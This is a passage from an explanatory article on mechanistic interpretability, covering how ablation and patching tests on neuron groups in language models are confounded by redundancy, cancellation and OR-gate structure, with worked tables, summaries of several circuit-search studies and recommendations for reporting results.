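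There are too many possible sets $R$ to test them all, and random sampling can miss the harmful ones. Suppose the kept neurons again add 4 to the margin, ten others add 0.6 each and another ten subtract 0.6 each. If the experimenter removes each of the 20 with probability one half, the answer flips only about once in 800 tries. An adversarial search, which looks for the most damaging subset, would remove the ten positive neurons and lower the margin to −2.

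*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) builds this requirement into a method that divides a model's weights, instead of its neurons, into small parts. An earlier version removed random combinations of the parts that a prompt didn't need. The new version searches for the combinations whose removal damages the output most, and trains the parts so that removing them does less damage. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, far smaller than the models in most of the neuron experiments.

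An adversarial test can also be too strict. If the search can choose a different subset for every prompt, it may add up many tiny, irrelevant effects until even a sound circuit fails. Requiring one subset for a whole batch of prompts reduces this problem. Resampling is another test. A cancellation that depends on setting the other neurons to zero or to their means will often disappear when those neurons instead take real values from several other prompts.

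Neither test penalises redundancy. If A or B alone can produce the answer, {A} and {B} each pass, whether or not the other is active. Passing shows that a set is sufficient, but other sets may be too.

### Enlarging the group step by step

An experimenter who needs a larger ablation can add neurons gradually and compare each result with that of ablating a random group of the same size. Suppose the clean margin is 8, each of 18 chosen neurons contributes 0.5 to it, and removing any other neuron lowers it by 0.002 on average. The table shows the expected margins if these effects add up.

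| Neurons removed | Margin, removing the chosen 18 first | Margin, removing only random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.0 | 7.99 |
| 18 | −1.0 | 7.96 |
| 1,000 | −3.0 | 6.0 |
| 5,000 | −11.0 | −2.0 |

Only the chosen group flips the answer when 18 neurons are removed, but random neurons flip it too when 5,000 are removed, so the flip alone is not evidence about the chosen group. The difference between the two columns is more informative. It reaches about 9 at 18 neurons and then stops growing, because further removals add the same damage to both.

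This levelling off suggests a complete group only when the neurons' effects add up. If the neurons can substitute for one another, the difference can stay close to zero until the last important one is ablated, and an experimenter who stops early would see the same flat line as for neurons that don't matter.

Repeating the measurements on unrelated prompts shows how much of the effect is general. If the margins fall equally fast on those prompts, the extra neurons are probably damaging the whole model. If the margins suddenly collapse on every prompt after one removal, that suggests a critical neuron, which the experimenter can test separately.

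Accuracy can hide the difference between the groups. On the prompt in the table, accuracy is zero for both groups at 5,000 neurons, even though removing the chosen neurons lowers the margin by 9 more than removing the other group.

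## What causal claims a partial test supports

Ablation experiments rely on a counterfactual idea of causation, whose modern version Mueller traces to the philosopher David Lewis. In 1973, Lewis proposed that B causally depends on A if B would have occurred had A occurred, and would not have occurred had A not occurred. Switching off a neuron tests the second condition. If the output changes, it depended on the neuron. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret because the neuron may still have been a cause. As Lewis later noted, dependence is enough for causation but isn't required for it.

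### Overdetermination and preemption

The counterfactual test fails when another cause could have produced the same effect. In overdetermination, both causes act, as when Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a bottle together and break it. In preemption, only one cause acts, as when Suzy's rock breaks the bottle and Billy's arrives a moment later and hits nothing. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's throw, so the test doesn't identify her throw as a cause.

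Mueller classes backup components as preemption and writes that simple ablations would find the main component but not its backup. This is true only if the backup compensates incompletely, as backups in language models usually do. If it compensated fully, ablating the main component alone would not change the output, so the test would miss the main component too.

The remedy is to test one neuron while either switching the other off or fixing it at the value it had in the undisturbed run. The table shows the effect of removing one neuron of a pair, assuming that either can produce the whole output.

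| Treatment of the other neuron | Overdetermination: remove either neuron | Preemption: remove the main neuron | Preemption: remove the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left free to respond | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Fixed at its clean value | No effect | Output lost | No effect |
| Switched off | Output lost | Output lost | Output lost |

When two neurons overdetermine an output, disturbing one has an effect only if the experimenter switches the other off. In a case of preemption, however, the same test also makes the backup neuron look like a cause, even though it contributed nothing in the undisturbed run. The test shows only that the backup can produce the output. Fixing the other neuron at its clean value identifies the neuron that produced the output in the undisturbed run, so the two tests together distinguish overdetermination from preemption.

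Both tests require the experimenter to know which other neuron to control. Under preemption, researchers can ablate the components they have found and look for others that then begin to have an effect. Under overdetermination, they may have no starting point, because no member of the group has an effect by itself. Mueller therefore concludes that researchers may have to search over sets of components.

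Missing a few redundant components may matter even when there are many to search through. Mueller argues that models may encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, in which case the omissions would systematically hide those kinds. Even if partial causes have measurable effects because neural networks are continuous, a search can still miss them. Researchers usually keep only components whose effects exceed a threshold, and a redundant neuron's effect can easily fall below it.

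Another way around redundancy is to measure a neuron's effect on a later component instead of the final output. This works if the neurons become interchangeable only after that component. Mueller tried it on a component of the small model Pythia-70M that helps continue numbered lists. In a circuit based on effects on the final output, this component had no visible inputs. Measuring effects on the component itself revealed a chain from detectors of specific numbers, through detectors of number sequences, to detectors of increasing sequences.

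A local effect doesn't establish an effect on the output, though. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. In the same way, a neuron can strongly affect a later neuron that strongly affects the output, and still have no effect on the output itself.

### A truth table for two paths

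Suppose information about a prompt can reach the output by path A or path B. In the table, 1 means a path has activations from the clean prompt, and 0 means it has activations from a corrupted prompt. An output of 1 is the clean answer.

| A | B | Output if either path is enough (OR) | Output if both are needed (AND) | Change from the clean run | Change from the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
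| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None | Restore both |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Corrupt A | Restore B |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Corrupt B | Restore A |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Corrupt both | None |

In Heimersheim and Nanda's OR circuit, corrupting either path alone doesn't change the output, and restoring either one after both are corrupted recovers it. In the AND circuit, corrupting one path is enough to change the output, and both must be intact to recover it.

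Corrupting A in the clean run and restoring B in the corrupted run both leave path A corrupted and path B clean. The conclusions differ because the experimenter compares that state with the clean run in the first case and the corrupted run in the second. Restoration reveals an OR circuit because it starts with the alternative path already switched off, which removes the overdetermination. In a real model the two states match less exactly, because a corrupted run also corrupts everything outside the two paths, which may include components that B needs to work.

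Both kinds of test miss some forms of redundancy. If any two of three paths are enough to produce the output, corrupting one in the clean run leaves two, so the output survives. Restoring only one in the corrupted run doesn't bring the output back. Each path therefore looks irrelevant in both tests, and the experimenter has to change two at once to see an effect. A crude metric can produce the same result even when effects add. In the softmax example with six equal neurons, removing one from the full group doesn't change the preferred answer, and neither does adding one to an empty group.

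### Why circuit searches find only half of an OR gate

Chen and colleagues, who experimented on OR, AND and ADDER gates in GPT-2 small, argue that OR gates are the main reason published circuits are incomplete. For example, a greedy search that starts from the clean run might first corrupt path A of an OR gate. The output doesn't change, so the search discards A and leaves it corrupted. Corrupting path B then makes the output collapse because A is no longer available, so the search keeps B and reports a circuit with one path. If it had started with B, it would have kept A instead.

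Gradient-based methods do worse. They estimate each path's effect while the other is intact, so they miss both. A third kind of search learns a mask, a set of on/off settings for all the connections, with a penalty for each connection kept. It keeps one path of an OR gate, since keeping the other would increase the penalty without improving the output. The mask's starting values determine which path is kept. The table shows how much of each gate Chen and colleagues expect a search to recover.

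| Gate | Corrupting the clean run: greedy or mask search | Corrupting the clean run: gradient estimate | Restoring the corrupted run: greedy or mask search | Restoring the corrupted run: gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | All of it | All of it | Part of it | None |
| OR | Part of it | None | All of it | All of it |
| ADDER | All of it | All of it | All of it | All of it |

These predictions held in a one-layer toy transformer with two attention heads. Each head outputs 1, and a later unit combines their sum $x$. The unit acts as an AND gate if it computes $\max(0,\; x - 1)$ and as an OR gate if it computes $1 - \max(0,\; 1 - x)$.

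A circuit can therefore pass one standard test and fail the other. The smallest circuit that preserves the output when everything else is corrupted needs every connection of the AND and ADDER gates but only one from each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal disables the behaviour needs every connection of the OR and ADDER gates but only one from each AND gate. Most searches are designed to preserve the output with as few connections as possible, which favours leaving out redundant ones.

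Chen and colleagues therefore ran each search in both directions and combined the results, which at most doubles the computation. They tested completeness by removing a circuit from GPT-2 small and measuring how well the model could still name the right person in sentences about Mary and John. Lower accuracy means the circuit contained more of what the model uses. The table gives the accuracy after removing circuits of 5,000 connections.

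| Search method | Circuit found by corrupting only | Circuit found by restoring only | Circuit found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (ACDC) | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| Gradient estimate (EAP) | 29% | 13% | 9% |
| Learned mask (Edge Pruning) | 21% | 11% | 11% |

The gradient method gained most, as expected, because it had missed OR gates completely. Restoration alone produced most of the improvement in completeness, and adding the other direction made little difference. The combination is still useful, because circuits found by restoration alone preserved the model's behaviour clearly less well when kept.

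The combined circuits also varied less between repeated searches. Across 30 random seeds, pairs of 1,000-connection circuits from the learned-mask method differed by about 90 more connections on average when the search used only corruption. For the greedy method, the increase was about 22 connections. This is consistent with a one-way search picking an arbitrary branch of each OR gate, though averaging two masks could also make the results more stable.

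Combining the two searches can also misclassify connections. If the corruption search keeps more connections than the restoration search, some ADDER connections appear only in the larger set and look like AND connections. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by giving the two circuits the same number of connections. They also acknowledge that the method can't identify other types of gate, such as XOR, where the output is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. In the circuit where any two of three paths are enough, a greedy search in either direction would find only two paths, and a gradient estimate would find none.

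### Searching for a set instead of ranking its members

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, search for the set of components that has the largest joint effect. With $N$ components and a maximum set size of $S$, the objective is

$$\max_{m \in \{0,1\}^N} \ell(D, m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i m_i \leq S$$

Setting $m_i = 1$ replaces component $i$'s activation with its value on an altered prompt, and setting $m_i = 0$ leaves the activation unchanged. $\ell(D, m)$ is the average effect over the dataset $D$.

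One prompt for gender bias is "The technician told the customer that she", and the altered prompt ends in "he". Yan and colleagues define the effect as the proportional change in the ratio between the probabilities of a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation, so the effect is 1 if the ratio doubles.

Testing every set is impossible. GPT2-medium has 384 attention heads, and there are more than $10^{52}$ ways to choose 38 of them. The researchers therefore let each $m_i$ take any value between 0 and 1, so that a component can be partly replaced:

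$$\bar h_i = (1 - m_i)\, f_i(\bar g_i) + m_i h'_i$$

Here $f_i(\bar g_i)$ is what the component would compute from its current input, and $h'_i$ is its activation on the altered prompt. Every $m_i$ starts at 0.5, and gradient descent then minimises

$$\frac{1}{1 + \ell(D, m)} + \lambda_1 \sum_i m_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i m_i(1 - m_i)$$

The first term rewards a large joint effect. The $\lambda_1$ term penalises large sets, and the $\lambda_2$ term pushes each $m_i$ towards 0 or 1. Both penalties grow during the search. After each pass through the data, the algorithm selects the components with values above a threshold, usually 0.5, and stops once no more than $S$ remain.

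Yan and colleagues compared this search with three alternatives. The ranking method tests each component alone and takes the top ones. Greedy selection repeatedly adds whichever component most increases the joint effect. The random method draws 1,000 sets and keeps the best. The table shows the results for attention heads in GPT2-medium on 44 gender-bias prompts.

| Method | Effect of 10% of heads | Effect of 40% of heads | Time in minutes |
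|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 random sets | 0.138 | 0.173 | 7.2 |
| Individual ranking | 0.191 | 0.205 | 2.8 |
| Greedy selection | 0.208 | 0.237 | 357 |
| Joint search | 0.203 | 0.233 | 1.6 |

The joint search nearly matched greedy selection in a tiny fraction of the time. It beat individual ranking by 6% with 10% of the heads and by 14% with 40%. These gains are modest, so individual ranking worked reasonably well here. When the researchers replaced pairs of heads in GPT2-small, the joint effect differed from the sum of the single effects by less than 0.005.

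The gap was much wider for MLP units, which here were coordinates of the MLP's output rather than neurons in its hidden layer. In DistilGPT2, ranking did slightly better with up to 2.5% of the units (14.9 against 11.8), but with up to 15% the joint search reached 2,308 and ranking only 149. In GPT2-medium, the joint search reached 68 million with up to 5% of the units. The metric is a ratio with no upper limit, so it can become very large when one continuation becomes extremely improbable. Such a value shows that the search found a powerful intervention, but it does not show that those units hold millions of times as much bias.

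The joint search can also miss a redundant group. Suppose the output is $\min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$, both inputs are 1, and replacing an input sets it to 0. Ranking gives both inputs a score of zero. The joint search starts by halving both, which lowers the sum to 1, so any further replacement lowers the output and the search can detect the pair. With three such inputs, halving them leaves a sum of 1.5, so the output is still at its cap and the gradient is zero. The penalty on set size then pushes the search to discard all three.

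Even a successful search finds only the set of components whose replacement changes the metric most, on average over many prompts. This doesn't establish how the model normally operates, and the model may not rely on that set for any particular answer.

### Which inferences hold

The table lists common results and what each supports, for the tested prompt, metric and type of intervention.

| Result | What it supports | What it doesn't show |
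|---|---|---|
| Removing a subset has no effect | The rest of the model can produce the output without it | That the subset contributes nothing, or that a larger group containing it is unimportant |
| Removing a subset has a weak effect, but more than a control group | The output depends on the subset to this extent while the other neurons remain | That the whole group has a weak effect, or an effect at least this large |
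| Removing a subset has a strong effect | The output depends heavily on the subset in this setting | That the subset is specific to this answer, works alone or is the complete group |
| Patching or steering a subset changes the answer | These activations can produce the new answer | That the original answer depended on the subset |
| Removing a group destroys the output | At least one member matters once certain others are gone | That any member is necessary by itself, or that every member matters |
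| Keeping a subset preserves the output when the rest of the tested layers is removed | The subset is enough against that background | That it is the only such subset, or that the model needs it |

If removing a subset of neurons leaves the output unchanged, the rest of the network is sufficient for that output, at least with the replacement values used. The subset may still have been contributing, because its members may be redundant with neurons elsewhere or may cancel one another.

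It is tempting to treat a weak effect as a minimum, on the grounds that removing the rest of the group could only do more damage. This is true only if the remaining members don't oppose the output. For a subset $S$ of a group $G$, the effect of removing the whole group is

$$\Delta(G) = \Delta(S) + \Delta(G \setminus S \mid S)$$

where the last term is the further fall in the margin when the experimenter removes the rest of the group after $S$. If that term is negative, the partial effect is larger than the full one. This is why removing two neurons that add 4 each lowers the margin more than also removing a third that subtracts 2.

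Opposing members seem to be common. Yan and colleagues report that in every model they evaluated, about half of the attention heads or MLP units raised the bias or factual metric when replaced, and the other half lowered it. In Llama-3.2-1B, replacing the top-ranked 10% of heads had an effect of 0.450 on one set of gender-bias prompts. Replacing more heads from the same ranking steadily reduced the effect, to 0.366 at 40%. A group could behave the same way if it includes members in later layers that counteract the others. An experimenter who claims a lower bound should therefore show that removing more members doesn't shrink the effect.

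A group can be necessary even if no single member is, as the OR circuit shows. But removing the members of a necessary group one at a time must take the output across the chosen threshold at some step, because the output is intact at the start and gone by the end. The neuron removed at that step is decisive, given the ones already removed. In the OR circuit, this is the last path removed.

Which neuron is decisive depends on the order of removal, so crediting it with the whole effect would be arbitrary. One solution is to average each neuron's effect over all possible orders, which gives its Shapley value. In the OR circuit, each path has an effect of 0 if removed first and 1 if removed last, so its Shapley value is 0.5. Testing every subset provides all the measurements needed to calculate Shapley values. They don't show whether neurons can replace each other, because two neurons whose effects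 add, each supplying half the output, would also get 0.5 each.

Even if removing a subset has a strong effect, the experimenter still has to check how the output changed. One of Yavuz's questions was which country contains the city where the Beatles formed. After patching, Qwen3-1.7B answered "Liverpool, England" instead of "England". This counts as a changed answer because it begins with the city, but it still names the right country. The neurons affected which word came first, but the model had not lost the fact.

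A sufficient subset supports a strong claim about the neurons outside it, because the output survived when all of them were removed at once. The claim about the neurons inside it is weaker, because some may be unnecessary. Removing those neurons one at a time is not enough to show that the subset is minimal. If their effects interact, removing any one could break the output even though a much smaller subset preserves it. Yavuz originally checked only single removals, then corrected the test to require that no smaller part of the subset be sufficient.

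### When several circuits explain the same behaviour

If different sets of neurons can each produce an answer, researchers can't speak of *the* circuit for that answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested how serious this problem is in networks small enough to check every possible explanation. They trained the networks, one of which had only two hidden layers of three neurons, on logical functions such as XOR.

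Many different parts of the XOR network reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Even for a single circuit, the researchers found several valid interpretations, each describing a different sequence of logical steps. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that implement them. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly under intervention, each in more than one place.

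This ambiguity arose because explanations that contradict one another met the same criteria. A better search couldn't have removed it, because the researchers had already examined all the candidates. But XOR has only four input combinations, so it is an easy test for a circuit to pass. A richer task might rule out more of the explanations.

The strongest claim for a language model comes from *All Circuits Lead to Rome* by Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied OR gates. They searched GPT-2 for alternative circuits, again using sentences about who receives a gift. Their search learned which connections between attention heads and MLPs to keep. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

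The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. With all other connections set to zero, each ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. Two sets of these sizes picked at random from the model's roughly 32,500 connections would share about 46. The actual overlap was about twice that, even though the search penalised overlap, but the researchers describe it as close to chance. As they collected more circuits, up to 20, the set of connections shared by all of them kept shrinking.

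Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms coexist in the model's normal operation, which they distinguish from a backup that appears only after an ablation. Their results give a reason to doubt this conclusion. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, no better than guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained.

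If the two circuits were independent alternatives, like the paths of an OR gate, the model should have still performed the task after one was removed. It didn't, so either some of the 96 shared connections are essential or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is silenced, as it was in the experiment. The search also favored circuits whose removal disabled the task, which biased it against finding simple OR alternatives.

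The researchers also found a circuit of just three connections. When they ruled out any one of the three, they could still find another good circuit. This shows that none of the three is indispensable, but not that the original circuit still works with only two. The three connections are also a larger mechanism than they sound, because they join whole attention heads and MLPs, and each MLP in GPT-2 small contains 3,072 neurons.

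Finding multiple circuits can reflect a defect in the method or a real property of the model. An experimenter can often tell which by removing circuit A, circuit B, and then both from the otherwise intact model. If the output survives each single removal but not the joint one, the model contains real alternatives. If either removal alone destroys the output, the circuits aren't independent alternatives in normal operation, even if each works in isolation. If the output survives all three removals, the model has another way to produce it.

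A loose threshold can create alternatives too. In the experiment on capital cities, the effects of the 12 neurons added up almost perfectly, so the neurons hardly substituted for one another. Yavuz had originally planned to count a subset as effective if it removed half of the clean margin, and no subset did. Lowering the threshold to half the full group's effect produced between 15 and 306 minimal subsets per question from the same neurons. Similarly, separate subsets that each flip an answer may reflect a narrow margin more than redundancy in the model.

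Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers may not always need a unique explanation. For someone who wants to predict or control a model, any circuit that does so reliably may be good enough. Someone who wants to know how the model normally reaches an answer needs stricter criteria, or several kinds of evidence that agree. The same applies to removing a behaviour, because disabling one of several real alternatives leaves the others in place. In a toy test on harmful answers by Chen and colleagues, removing a circuit found by an existing method cut accuracy at reproducing those answers from 93% to about 30%, while removing one found by searching in both directions cut it to 13%.

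### What a report should state

A report on a group of neurons should state how the researchers chose the group's members and size, and whether they tested the group on the prompts they used to choose it. The choice matters because neurons outside the group were never candidates, so a subset that is minimal among 12 chosen neurons may not be minimal in the whole model.

Next, the report should show how the effect changes with the number of neurons disturbed. For each subset size, Yavuz plots the median effect, the range covering the middle 90% of subsets, and the effect of the strongest subset. For a group of 40 neurons, testing 200 random subsets of each size from 1 to 39 would take 7,800 interventions, or about eight seconds at 1,000 a second. Random samples give a good estimate of the median but can easily miss the strongest subset, so the experimenter should search for that separately.

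Researchers should also report the clean margin, because it affects whether a group looks indispensable. They should set the threshold for a meaningful effect before seeing the results and disclose any later change, as Yavuz did. Controls should include many random groups and a content-matched test. Researchers should also report the type of intervention and the token position, since a result for one type or position may not hold for another.

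The resulting claim should be equally specific. For the Lion King question in Qwen3-1.7B, the tests support the claim that patching four neurons at the last token can change the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". They do not establish that the model normally depends on those four neurons to answer "Scar", or that the 12 candidates include every neuron that contributes to that answer.
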